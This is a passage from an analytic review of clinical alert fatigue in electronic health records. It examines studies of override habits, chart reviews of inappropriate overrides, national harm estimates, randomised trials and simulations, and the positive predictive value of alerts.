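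The paper's subtitle calls it a randomized controlled study, but the randomisation does not show what caused the decline. Embi and Leonard randomised physicians to receive the alerts or not, and those who received none had no response rate for comparison. The decline is therefore a trend within one group, and anything else that changed over the 36 weeks could have contributed to it. A staggered start would have helped separate the effect of exposure from those other changes. If some physicians had first received the alert in week 30 and responded to half of them, while those who had received alerts from the start responded to a third, exposure would be the likely cause.

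The referrals suggest that something other than attention changed. They fell from about 33% of alerts to 9%, according to Health Data Management, so roughly two in three responses led to a referral at the start and only one in four at the end. If physicians had just stopped reading the alerts, they would have responded less often, but their remaining responses would not obviously have produced so many fewer referrals. A shortage of suitable patients would better explain the drop. Once physicians have referred the patients who were willing, the alert mostly appears for those who refused or turned out not to qualify. Physicians may also have lost interest in the trial. Embi and Leonard suggested that such an alert might eventually not be worth even a minimal disruption, which is sensible whatever the cause.

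The physicians also saw the alert rarely. Fierce Healthcare reports a total of 907 alerts, or about five per physician, which is one every seven weeks. Physicians seem unlikely to become numb to an alert at that rate, unless the numbness came mostly from other alerts. Responses fell faster among community physicians than among university-based physicians, who may regard recruiting for trials as part of their job, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0489).

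### A depression alert before and after June 2019

Murad and colleagues found that physicians responded to between 50% and 60% of the UCLA depression alerts each month from September 2017 to January 2019, with little change. That period of about 16 months is nearly twice as long as the whole trial-alert study. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders in the same visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then fell gradually over many months. The fall began before the health system upgraded its record software that November and before California's Covid shutdown the following March, so neither event can have started it.

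The gradual fall in responses after a sudden increase in competing reminders suggests that something built up over time, such as physicians' experience that reminders in general were seldom worth their time. Most of that experience must have come from other reminders, since the median physician saw only 72 depression alerts in 41 months. The pattern doesn't fit well with the simplest version of desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert just because it has been around for a while. It doesn't fit pure overload well either, because a sudden increase in reminders should reduce responses immediately.

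Response rates were lower only at higher levels of exposure. After adjustment, physicians in the group with the fewest recent reminders responded to 39% of depression alerts, and those in the next group responded to 42%. In the two groups with still more reminders, the rates were 32% and 20%. Murad and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of reminders may make physicians more responsive, perhaps because they learn to use the reminders.

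One weakness of the monthly figures is that different physicians may have contributed to them at different times. Response rates varied widely between physicians, from 7% to 72% among the middle half. If a few clinics with unresponsive physicians began to screen more patients in 2019, the monthly average would have fallen even if no physician's response rate had changed. The separate analysis that compared physicians with themselves still linked recent exposure to lower response, but it did not reproduce the monthly curve.

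### Override as a habit

Baysari and colleagues studied the question on the ward instead of through computer logs. Wang and colleagues report that *Alert override as a habitual behavior* drew on field observations and interviews with physicians. An observer may notice that a doctor closes an alert while talking to a colleague, but the log would record the same override if she had carefully considered the alert's clinical merits.

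A habit needs a stable setting, frequent repetition and a result that rewards the action, and hospital alerts provide all three. A similar box appears at the same point in the same task several times a day, and dismissing it lets the doctor get on with her work. Baysari and colleagues doubt that clinicians with too many alerts are reading them. Overload can therefore start a habit that could continue after the overload ends. A doctor who learned to click through alerts on a busy ward might keep doing so on a quiet one.

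If these findings are right, a hospital cannot assume that an override rate reflects its doctors' considered judgment of an alert. Suppose doctors override two similar-looking alerts 95% of the time, one for a trivial drug interaction and one for a dangerous one. A hospital that retires alerts based on override rates would remove both, although hardly anyone had read the second. A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and keep a useless alert because it believes doctors would heed it if they paid attention.

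The share of alerts that doctors read may also depend on their seniority. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Baysari and others in which senior doctors read 17% of the alerts they received and junior doctors read 78%. The same override rate would then mean different things in the two groups. But Wang and colleagues found similar dismissal times at every rank for their catheter alert, so this difference may not hold everywhere.

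### Ten dismissals for every answer

Wang and colleagues could follow the catheter alert from its first day because the hospital in Singapore had built it specially and no doctor there had seen it before. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of its 66,049 appearances. The alert kept coming back until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it, so this rate doesn't necessarily mean near-total neglect.

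The doctors answered the remaining 5,813 alerts instead of dismissing them, an average of about three answers for each of the 1,874 patients. An answer was supposed to silence the alert, so it must have returned for some patients, perhaps when they received a new catheter. There were about ten dismissals for every answer, but a ward that reviewed every catheter could have the same ratio if a doctor dealt with the alert on about the eleventh opening of each record. The dismissal rate therefore partly measures how often doctors open records. The average of three answers may also hide the patients one would worry about, those whose alerts nobody answered.

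To measure habit, Wang and colleagues used the formula from the first section, H(next) = H + α × (a − H). After each dismissal, habit strength H moves towards 1 by a fraction α of the distance left. If a doctor starts at 0 and dismisses the alert n times in a row, her habit strength is:

H = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

One answer then multiplies H by (1 − α). These are the results for the three learning rates that Wang and colleagues tried:

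| Learning rate α | H after 10 dismissals | H after 10 dismissals and one answer | H after 60 dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.453 |
| 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.381 | 0.954 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.586 | 0.998 |

At every learning rate, a single answer does little to undo ten dismissals. But this follows from the formula, and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rates in advance instead of estimating them from what the doctors did. Sixty dismissals produce a complete habit at one rate and less than half of one at another. The researchers also got similar results when they replaced H with simpler measures, such as the share of past alerts a doctor had dismissed. Their data therefore show that doctors who have been dismissing the alert tend to keep dismissing it, but don't specifically support this account of how the habit grows.

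Wang and colleagues report that when H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. They compared each doctor with herself at other times, so the result is not just due to some doctors dismissing more alerts than others. It could still be due to the patients, since a sound reason for leaving a catheter in, and so for dismissing the alert, often lasts for days.

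### What a faster response means

How quickly doctors respond to an alert might seem a better guide to habit than whether they dismiss it. On average, they took 5.90 seconds to deal with the catheter alert the first time they saw it and 2.43 seconds the sixtieth time. The alert's 18-word guideline takes about four and a half seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so most doctors had time to read it the first time, but few had time to read all of it the sixtieth time.

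Part of this fall could have happened without any doctor clicking faster. The doctors saw an average of 57 catheter alerts each, so many never reached a sixtieth. Those who did presumably opened many records or left the alert unanswered, and they may have been quicker from the start. Answering the alert with a reason for keeping the catheter also takes longer than dismissing it. If doctors answered a larger share of the early alerts than of the later ones, the average time would fall even if each kind of response took as long as before.

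If individual doctors did get faster, the cause could be habit or ordinary familiarity with the guideline. Unlike familiarity, habit should make a doctor's speed depend on how consistently she has dismissed the alert, as well as on how often she has seen it. Wang and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. In a simple comparison across all the alerts, raising H from 0 to 1 was associated with a response about 2.4 seconds faster. When they compared each doctor with herself, the difference fell to about 1.2 seconds and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

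Doctors dismissed 13.2% of the alerts in under a second, which is the best evidence that they were not reading them. Wang and colleagues reasonably regard these dismissals as automatic, but a doctor may have thought about the catheter before the alert appeared. This alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, so doctors could expect it. Some of the Australian doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said they often knew from what they were doing which alert was about to appear. A doctor who has already decided that the catheter should stay in can be ready to click before the box opens.

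New patients can help separate the two explanations, because each requires a new decision. If a doctor dismisses the alert as quickly for a new patient as for one whose record she is viewing for the tenth time, she is probably acting out of habit. If she slows down for the new patient, she was only saving time on decisions she had already made. Wang and colleagues counted how many times each doctor had seen the alert for each patient, so they could have checked this, but they used the count only as a control.

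For now, response times are most useful for showing that a doctor cannot have read an alert. A doctor who dismisses a long, unfamiliar warning in two seconds probably hasn't read it, but we can infer very little from an equally quick dismissal of a familiar one. Long response times are also hard to interpret because, as Newton and colleagues point out, a doctor who takes twenty seconds may be considering the advice carefully or struggling to work out what the alert means.

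### What clinicians say about timing, role and relevance

Interviews can reveal reasons that logs don't record. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) adds interviews with 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to those with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Fifteen of the Boston staff were clinicians who received the alerts, and the rest helped to choose, design or maintain them. Neither group is a representative sample. Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians, and only four agreed to take part. Colleagues suggested the other eleven. People who volunteer to discuss alerts may also have unusually strong feelings about them.

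Clinicians in both countries complained about the timing of alerts. The Australians said that fatigue got worse on ward rounds, at the end of a shift, and on after-hours shifts when they were covering several wards. Some also mentioned the start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond properly. One clinician in Boston said that alerts were better in the afternoon, when doctors wrote their notes. Timing also helps explain the high dismissal rate in Singapore, where 45.6% of the catheter alerts appeared during ward rounds. Clinicians there often dismissed the alert to postpone it, since it would come back.

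Doctors also ignored alerts that seemed to be someone else's responsibility. "If it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job," one Australian doctor said of alerts that went to a whole team. Others clicked through warnings about drugs that a senior colleague had told them to prescribe. But one doctor was always grateful for alerts about discharge medications, because of the legal responsibility for a mistake. The catheter alert went to any doctor who opened the record, presumably including some who had no say over the catheter. That may be one reason stable differences between doctors accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissals that Wang and colleagues' other measures did not explain.

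The Boston clinicians accepted that an alert about a serious danger would sometimes be wrong, and wanted a higher threshold only for less critical alerts. They still disliked the hospital's sepsis alerts, which they said were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. The Australians objected when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived together, but they did not mind a large number of alerts in itself. Ancker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their logs.

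These interviews also limit the habit argument. Khan and Schnipper found that clinicians regarded alerts about interactions and allergies as "good to know" even though the alerts often did not change the treatment. Some of the Australians found an alert useful because it made them think for a moment, although they then overrode it. An override therefore does not show whether the doctor considered the alert.

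Wang and colleagues suggested periodically changing how alerts look, but one Australian doctor thought the effect would wear off "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple" once an alert had appeared twenty times in a day. The same doctor paid most attention to alerts of about ten words. Several others described learning how to treat alerts by watching their colleagues click through them. New doctors may therefore arrive with the habit of clicking through alerts or pick it up in their first week. If they do, a starting habit strength of 0 would be too low for a new alert, even one that looks different from the rest.

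None of the Australian doctors described being entirely unaffected by fatigue, but some reported less than others. Some saw alerts as part of the job, or as another chance to check the whole picture. Another doctor, who found the record system's alerts ineffective, said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". On a questionnaire about fatigue from those alerts, this doctor might score as well as a colleague who read every one carefully, so a hospital would need to check such reports against its logs.

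Newton and colleagues add that if AI made alerts nearly always right, busy doctors might develop the opposite habit and accept them automatically. The researchers had no data on this, since the doctors they interviewed used only conventional alerts, but it follows from the habit account, in which people repeat whichever response has usually worked.

### Why the new reminders in New York did not fade

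Embi and Leonard found a steady decline, whereas Ancker and colleagues found no consistent decline for their six new reminders. The New York study may have had too little data to detect one. Embi and Leonard's decline of 2.7% every two weeks amounts to about 30% over six months, which would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. A reminder needed only 50 appearances, or about eight a month, to be included in the New York analysis. At that minimum, clinicians would have gone from accepting 1.6 reminders a month to accepting 1.1. Most of the six probably appeared more often than that, but such a gradual decline would still be easy to miss.

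The starting points also differed. Physicians initially responded to about half of the trial alerts and about half of the depression alerts, while the New York clinicians accepted only about a fifth of reminders overall. This lower rate would be expected if heavy exposure to other reminders had already desensitised them, a possibility Ancker and colleagues acknowledged.

Responses to some alerts may instead have declined because fewer suitable patients remained. The only New York reminder with a clear early peak and decline was for the flu vaccine, which fewer patients need as the winter goes on. A clinical trial also runs out of willing candidates, and the steep fall in referrals suggests that this one did. The depression alert appeared only when a patient's latest questionnaire indicated depression, so there were always new cases to act on, and physicians' response to it held steady for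 16 months. With so few alerts to compare, this pattern could be a coincidence, but the explanation fits all three studies without assuming that doctors in New York tire less easily than doctors elsewhere. A hospital that sees the response to an alert decline should therefore check which patients still trigger it, and which other alerts have been added, before concluding that its doctors have stopped paying attention.

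## Expert reviews of overridden alerts

A low acceptance rate matters to patients only if some of the dismissed alerts warranted action. To find out how many did, researchers review patients' charts for a sample of overridden alerts and judge whether each override was appropriate. Few studies of alerts do this, and the results vary too much by alert type and hospital to be summarized by a single percentage.

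### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers first agree on criteria for each type of alert. For the family doctor who prescribed an antibiotic to a man on warfarin, they might call the override appropriate only if the chart shows a clotting test within the week. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) examined 23 studies of overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that researchers usually based the criteria on published guidelines and their own clinical experience. The reviewers were mostly pharmacists and physicians, who settled disagreements by discussion.

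One of the 23 is a study by Wong and colleagues of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two clinical pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017, and a physician decided the cases on which they could not agree. Their criteria included whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. The pharmacists agreed 92.1% of the time, and Wong and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

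κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the studies that Poly and colleagues collected had values from 0.79 to 0.97. These values may slightly overstate how well the reviewers agreed. If the two pharmacists had only two verdicts to choose from and each called 82% of overrides appropriate, they would agree on about 70% by chance, and 92.1% agreement would give a kappa of 0.74. The published 0.89 may come from a finer set of categories. The pharmacists initially disagreed about some 190 overrides, and the study eventually judged about 450 inappropriate.

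Reviewers can also agree closely on criteria that are too generous. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 338 of 496 overridden interaction alerts appropriate (68.2%). For 121 of the 338, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43 of those cases. Counting the other 78 overrides as inappropriate would lower the share to 52.4%. The researchers drew the sample from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so neither figure describes clinicians in general.

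Hindsight can also bias reviewers. If the man on warfarin bled ten days later, a reviewer who knows this may think the doctor careless, though the same decision would look sensible if the man had recovered. Fixed criteria limit this bias. Hiding the outcome from whoever judges the override also helps, but this is difficult when the outcome is in the same chart as the evidence, as it often is. Wong and colleagues took the reverse precaution of not telling the reviewers who assessed harm whether the override had been appropriate.

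Hindsight can also favor the doctor, because a reviewer with the full chart and no patient waiting may find a good reason for an override that the doctor never thought of. The reviewer can therefore judge an override appropriate even if the doctor closed the alert without reading it. If nearly all the alerts are useless, a doctor who dismisses every one out of habit will still have a high rate of appropriate overrides.

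### Which overrides were mistakes

Nanji and colleagues reviewed overrides by outpatient clinicians from 2009 to 2011. The first two columns of figures below come from Poly and colleagues' tables. The last is calculated from them, assuming the overrides reviewed were typical of their kind.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
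|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Preferred substitute drug | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Clinicians overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, yet made about eleven times as many mistakes with the kidney alerts. The similar rates would suggest fatigue under Ray and colleagues' test, but the same clinicians overrode far fewer of the duplicate-drug alerts, so they were evidently still distinguishing between some alerts.

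Nanji and colleagues found a similar pattern among inpatients at one hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Reviewers judged 40% of the overrides inappropriate. They approved of 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for age alerts and 2.2% for kidney-function alerts. Clinicians overrode almost three-quarters of all the alerts. Poly and colleagues give the override rate as 46.2%, the bottom of their published range. This looks like an error, because the rates they list for three of the study's alert types run from 51.9% to 81.9%.

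Expert reviews have not settled whether clinicians are usually right to override allergy alerts. Slight, Beeler and Seger studied allergy alerts for 29,420 patients at a Harvard teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices, and reviewers judged 94% of outpatient overrides and 96.5% of inpatient overrides appropriate. The inpatient figure is identical to the one from Nanji and colleagues, and the study periods overlap, so the two studies may have drawn on some of the same alerts. But *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at the two Saudi hospitals wrongly overrode allergy alerts more often than any other type.

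Findings vary even more for interaction alerts. In the table compiled by Poly and colleagues, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 84%. The 0% comes from only 15 overrides in intensive care, which clinicians had justified by calling the warning inaccurate. But small samples don't explain why Nanji and colleagues found 12% among outpatients while *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 68.2% for primary care in the same three years. The alerts and the criteria may both have differed, and credible figures can be cited to argue either that doctors override interaction alerts recklessly or that they do so sensibly.

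In intensive care, Wong and colleagues' reviewers judged 81.6% of overrides appropriate. The kidney alerts suggest that a high rate like this isn't necessarily good news about the doctors. Reviewers judged 87.5% of overridden kidney alerts appropriate, up from only 27% in an earlier study of intensive care at the same hospital, covering 2009 to 2011. The rate rose because the alerts had become worse. Between the two studies, the hospital had replaced its own software with a commercial system and lost years of tailoring. Potassium and magnesium orders, which had set off no kidney alerts in the old system, accounted for half of the reviewed kidney overrides in the new one, and Wong and colleagues considered those alerts clinically insignificant.

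By contrast, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take, and reviewers judged just 3 of the 21 overrides they examined appropriate. When an alert is usually right and clinicians usually follow it, the few overrides are likely to be mistakes. A hospital that ranked its alerts by the share of appropriate overrides would put these last, although they were probably the best.

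*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the 2026 study of allergy alerts, used statements in the record that a patient had tolerated a drug, rather than a panel of experts, to identify false alerts. This method can cover far more alerts than a pharmacist could read, but it identifies only one reason why an alert may be wrong.

### Whether patients came to harm

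Wong and colleagues also checked what happened to the patients. In 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, the patient received the drug, and 56 of those were followed by an adverse drug event (an injury from a medication). The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of organ failure, the odds of an adverse drug event were about six times as high after inappropriate overrides.

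This is the most direct evidence that experts can pick out the dangerous overrides, but it is weaker than it sounds. Fifty-two of the 56 events were only possible ones, which could have had another cause. Most of the serious events were lengthened QT intervals on the heart tracing, which signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. Wong and colleagues counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an injury, even if the patient felt nothing. The reviewers' criteria for an appropriate override also included the patient's starting QT interval. An override for a patient who starts at 490 is more likely to be classed as inappropriate, and that patient is also more likely to pass 500, with or without the new drug. The analysis did not adjust for the starting interval, so the method itself may have produced some of the sixfold difference.

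The average rate across all 1,636 was about 3.4 events per 100, close to the rate for appropriate overrides, so only about 80 of those patients' alerts can have been inappropriate overrides. These would account for roughly 13 of the events, and the other 43 or so followed overrides that the experts had approved. Eliminating every inappropriate override would therefore not have prevented most of the events. In intensive care, a doctor may be right to accept a risk, and some patients will still be harmed.

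The hospital's earlier study weakly supports the same conclusion. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), it covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts and found that adverse drug events were more likely after mistaken overrides. It identified only seven adverse drug events, too few to estimate the size of the difference.

### Warfarin alerts at a veterans' hospital

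These reviews show that some overrides are mistakes, but not that a large number of alerts causes them. *Provider and pharmacist responses to warfarin drug-drug interaction alerts* (Miller, Boro and colleagues, 2011) came closer to addressing whether it does. The study covered 18 months at one Veterans Affairs hospital in the United States and included 137 admissions of 133 patients in which a critical alert warned that another drug interacted with warfarin. Four substances, including the heart drug amiodarone and the vitamin E in a multivitamin, accounted for three-quarters of the interactions.

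The researchers reviewed the charts and found that prescribers had responded appropriately in only 27 of the 137 admissions (19.7%). The only factor they found that distinguished the inappropriate responses was the number of noncritical alerts the prescriber had to deal with at the same time (p = 0.01).

Miller and colleagues judged the response to one critical alert, so their result avoids the denominator problem in the New York study and concerns mistakes instead of clicks. If the finding is right, trivial alerts waste a doctor's time and also make her more likely to mishandle a critical one. Ancker and colleagues cited the finding as evidence for cognitive overload.

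This is still one small, retrospective study, and Miller and colleagues warned that other interacting drugs could have confounded it. A patient who takes fifteen medicines sets off more noncritical alerts than one who takes five, and is also harder to treat correctly. The comparison depends on just 27 appropriate responses, and its p-value of 0.01 does not measure how large the difference was. That p-value is also weaker evidence when the result was picked out from several candidates. If the researchers had tested ten unrelated factors, at least one would have had about a 10% chance of reaching 0.01 by luck.

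It is also unclear how dangerous the inappropriate responses were. Miller and colleagues concluded that fatigue might explain the many inappropriate "over-ride text responses", the reasons that clinicians type when they dismiss an alert. But a doctor who types "ok" may still have arranged the right blood test. The hospital's pharmacists responded appropriately in only 9.5% of admissions, a lower rate than its prescribers, and it seems more likely that they were careless about the text box than that they mishandled nine patients in ten. Patients had 50 adverse drug events from warfarin, and reviewers rated 80% of these as mild or having no clinical effect. Warfarin often causes adverse events without any drug interaction, so these events cannot all be blamed on the responses.

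The finding is therefore a good reason to run a larger study of the same kind, with many critical alerts and a record of what else was on the screen. Murad and colleagues' depression study was much larger and also found that competing reminders reduced the response to one alert, but nobody judged whether the physicians were wrong not to respond.

### Where the national estimate comes from

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, estimated that clinicians in the United States inappropriately overrode 5.5 million medication alerts for hospital inpatients in 2014, resulting in about 196,600 adverse drug events. This is the most quoted estimate of the harm done by mistaken overrides. Wang and colleagues, who cite it, say it is based on a total of 57.6 million overrides.

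Nobody counted these alerts or events. Slight and colleagues started with 40,990 inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital and used regression models to estimate how many medication orders the country's 29.7 million adult inpatient discharges would have produced. They took the other inputs from earlier studies. Dividing each national figure by the one before it gives the rates that the estimate implies:

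| Step | National figure | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 1.07 billion | 36 per discharge |
| Alerts | 78.8 million | 7.4 per 100 orders |
| Overrides | 57.6 million | 73% of alerts |
| Inappropriate overrides | 5.5 million | 9.5% of overrides |
| Adverse drug events | 196,600 | 3.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides |

The fourth rate is the most questionable. Nanji and colleagues judged 40% of inpatient overrides inappropriate, and Wong and colleagues 18.4% in intensive care. At 40%, with everything else unchanged, the estimate would be 23 million inappropriate overrides and about 820,000 adverse drug events. The number of alerts per order is also uncertain because it depends on the software. When Brigham and Women's Hospital changed systems in 2015, its alerts increased about fivefold. An increase that large would also multiply the estimated harm by five, unless the extra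 alerts were mostly trivial, as many seem to have been.

The last step assumes that the overrides caused all the events, though some of the patients would have been harmed anyway. The estimate is useful for showing that a small rate of harm adds up across a billion orders, but it could be off by more than a factor of two, even though it is given to four significant figures.

Slight and colleagues estimated that the injuries cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion, and that the time clinicians and pharmacists spent responding to alerts, about eight seconds per alert, cost $16.9 million. On these figures, mistaken overrides cost at least fifty times as much as the interruptions, so a hospital that silenced alerts only to save time could easily lose money if it silenced a few useful ones.

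### Two clinics with the same override rate

Suppose two clinics each show 10,000 alerts in a year and override 90% of them. At the first, 400 alerts warrant a change in treatment, and the doctors act on 360 of them. The second has better software, so 1,600 alerts warrant a change, but the doctors act on only 640. Suppose also that one in 20 mistaken overrides injures a patient, a rate a little above the national estimate and well below the one in intensive care.

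| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Alerts that warranted a change | 400 | 1,600 |
| Of these, acted on | 360 (90%) | 640 (40%) |
| Inappropriate overrides | 40 | 960 |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Patients injured | 2 | 48 |

The second clinic injures 24 times as many patients through mistaken overrides, but the override rate does not show this difference. The share of appropriate overrides shows it only faintly, since 89.3% sounds reassuring and is higher than the share in the Boston intensive care units. The clinics differ most clearly in the share of warranted alerts that doctors acted on. Reviewers must examine accepted alerts as well as overridden ones to measure that share.

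*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) is unusual because its reviewers examined 182 alerts that were not overridden as well as 200 that were. They found only 28 of the 382, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts clinicians often overrode, so the share may be higher for alerts in general. Still, if only 7.3% of a set of alerts are relevant, a doctor could override 90% of them without making a mistake.

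An override rate becomes informative once somebody knows roughly how many alerts deserve action. If W is the share of alerts that do and O is the share overridden, the share of alerts that are mistakenly overridden, M, must lie within these limits:

W + O − 1 ≤ M ≤ the smaller of W and O

If half of all alerts deserve action and doctors override 90%, they must be wrongly dismissing at least 40 alerts in every 100, however sensible each override seems. If 7.3% deserve action, doctors with the same override rate could be missing anywhere from none to all of the relevant alerts. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes kidney alerts that clinicians overrode 100% of the time, which means they missed every relevant one. Even so, reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate where the alert had advised a change of dose.

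Override rates are no better at identifying careless doctors. In the study of kidney-related drug alerts for outpatients described earlier, reviewers judged about 28% of frequent overriders' overrides appropriate, compared with 32% of other doctors', a small difference in a sample of 250. Whether the drug was new to the patient mattered more. Reviewers approved of about a third of the overrides for renewals, but only 2 of 44 for new drugs. A hospital with time to check only a few charts would therefore learn more from overridden alerts for new drugs than from those overridden by the doctors who override most.

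## Randomised trials and simulations

Chart reviewers can identify mistaken overrides, but they can't easily tell what caused them, because doctors who see more alerts also tend to have different patients and habits. Experimenters can remove these differences by randomly assigning doctors to receive different alerts. If the groups then respond in clearly different ways, the alerts are probably the cause. Researchers have run experiments on how often alarms are right and how hard they are to dismiss, but none of the experiments described here randomly varied how many alerts or repeats clinicians saw. This is the main gap in the case that alert volume causes fatigue.

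### Public health messages in Seattle

*Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) seems to fill this gap. The study was part of a randomised trial among 528 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health professionals in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Every three months, the researchers sent some participants a public health message by email, fax or text and sent others nothing. They phoned 5 to 10 days later to ask what participants remembered. For each additional message per week from the local health department, participants had 41% lower odds of recalling the study's message (odds ratio 0.59, interval 0.39 to 0.87). Ancker and colleagues cite this result in support of cognitive overload.

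But Baseman and colleagues randomised only the channel, so the 41% is an observational result. How many other messages participants received depended on whether they had signed up for the health department's email lists, which fewer than a quarter had done, and on how much the department sent. The researchers call the message rate "an uncontrolled variable" and acknowledge that subscribers may differ from other people in ways that bias the estimate.

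The drop is also smaller than it sounds, because it is a drop in the odds of recall rather than the probability. In the fitted model, someone who received no other messages had about a 68% chance of recalling the first message in the analysis, and someone who received one a week had about a 56% chance.

The researchers analysed only people who remembered receiving some public health message, and this selection alone could produce such a drop. Suppose 100 subscribers and 100 non-subscribers get the study's message, and 50 in each group remember it. Of the 50 subscribers who forgot it, 30 remember another message from the department, so they stay in the analysis and count as failures. Only 10 of the 50 non-subscribers who forgot it remember another message, and the other 40 drop out. Recall then appears to be 63% among subscribers (50 of 80) and 83% among non-subscribers (50 of 60), although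 both groups remembered the message equally well.

Even a sound result about recall would be weak evidence about acceptance. A doctor may read about an outbreak, test the right patient that afternoon and forget a week later where she heard of it, or she may remember the message and do nothing. Baseman and colleagues say they could not link a failure to recall a message with a failure to act on it. Clinical alerts also appear while the doctor is deciding, so she doesn't need to remember them for a week.

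To test the effect of volume, the researchers would have had to randomly assign participants to get either one or four extra messages a week. Embi and Leonard didn't randomise the volume of their clinical trial alerts either.

### Eighteen doctors and thirteen alerts

In a simulation, researchers can decide in advance how doctors should respond to each alert. For *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (2010), van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues asked 18 residents (doctors training in a specialty) at a Rotterdam teaching hospital to enter prescriptions for six invented patients. The researchers designed the prescriptions to set off 13 drug alerts. The correct response was to override seven of them and change the order for the other six. The residents worked under time pressure in a noisy room, with interruptions from a pager, and believed they were testing how easy the software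 was to use. The researchers watched them and then asked them to explain what they had done.

The thesis version, van der Sijs's *Understanding drug safety alert handling*, gives the fullest counts. The residents overrode 154 of the 204 alerts that appeared. The researchers could judge 211 responses, including some in which a resident had foreseen an alert and avoided it. They found 63 of the 211 (30%) wrong. In 51 cases the action was wrong, and in the other 12 the resident did the right thing for a wrong reason.

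Only eight of the 63 errors (13%) were automatic, meaning that the resident hadn't noticed the alert or could not say why they had dismissed it. These eight made up less than 4% of the 211 responses. In 40 errors, the residents applied a rule that was false or did not fit the case, and in the other 15 they reasoned their way to a wrong answer about something less familiar.

The residents made the most errors with captopril, a blood pressure drug. If a patient who already takes a diuretic starts captopril at a normal dose, their blood pressure can fall dangerously. The software did not check which drug came first, so doctors usually saw this alert when the combination was harmless and had learned to override it. In the simulation, the patient was already taking the diuretic, and 15 of the 18 residents responded wrongly. Several explained that this was a standard combination, or that they would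 monitor the patient's blood pressure. However, all 18 responded correctly to a thousandfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, and 15 of them corrected it before the alert could appear.

These residents were evidently still paying attention to some dangers. Their mistakes with captopril fit the account in which clinicians learn how often an alert is useful. They also show how that learning can lead to errors, since overriding the captopril alert was usually right and the alert looked the same when overriding it was wrong.

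The evidence for automatic dismissal comes from very few people. One resident made three of the eight automatic errors. Three of the eight also involved the same window, in which a second warning replaced the first as soon as the resident dismissed it. The residents may have thought their first click had not registered. "I hit the button and suddenly it was gone," one of them said. Software that showed the two warnings separately might have prevented those errors, even if the residents were tired of alerts.

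However, the interviews may have hidden some automatic dismissals. A doctor who dismisses an alert without thinking can still give a sensible reason when asked a few minutes later, and van der Sijs acknowledges that such cases would have counted as reasoned decisions.

The simulation had no comparison group, so it can't show whether fewer alerts or a quieter room would have reduced the errors. The researchers judged that five residents had alert fatigue, mainly because these residents complained about the number of alerts or admitted to skipping them. Thirteen alerts in one session are very unlikely to have caused this fatigue, which the residents had presumably developed on the wards. Only 19 of the 90 invited residents completed the test, and they may have been unusually patient with the software or unusually annoyed by it.

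### When most alarms are false

The standard measure of how far an alarm deserves to be believed is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

This depends on how common the danger is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a hospital's software catches 90% of dangerous prescriptions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. For 10,000 prescriptions, the results would be:

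| | 1 in 100 prescriptions is dangerous | 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 495 | about 500 |
| PPV | 15% | 1.8% |

The same software's alerts are therefore correct about one time in seven at a hospital with many dangerous prescriptions and one time in 57 at a hospital with few, so better prescribers see a higher proportion of false alerts.

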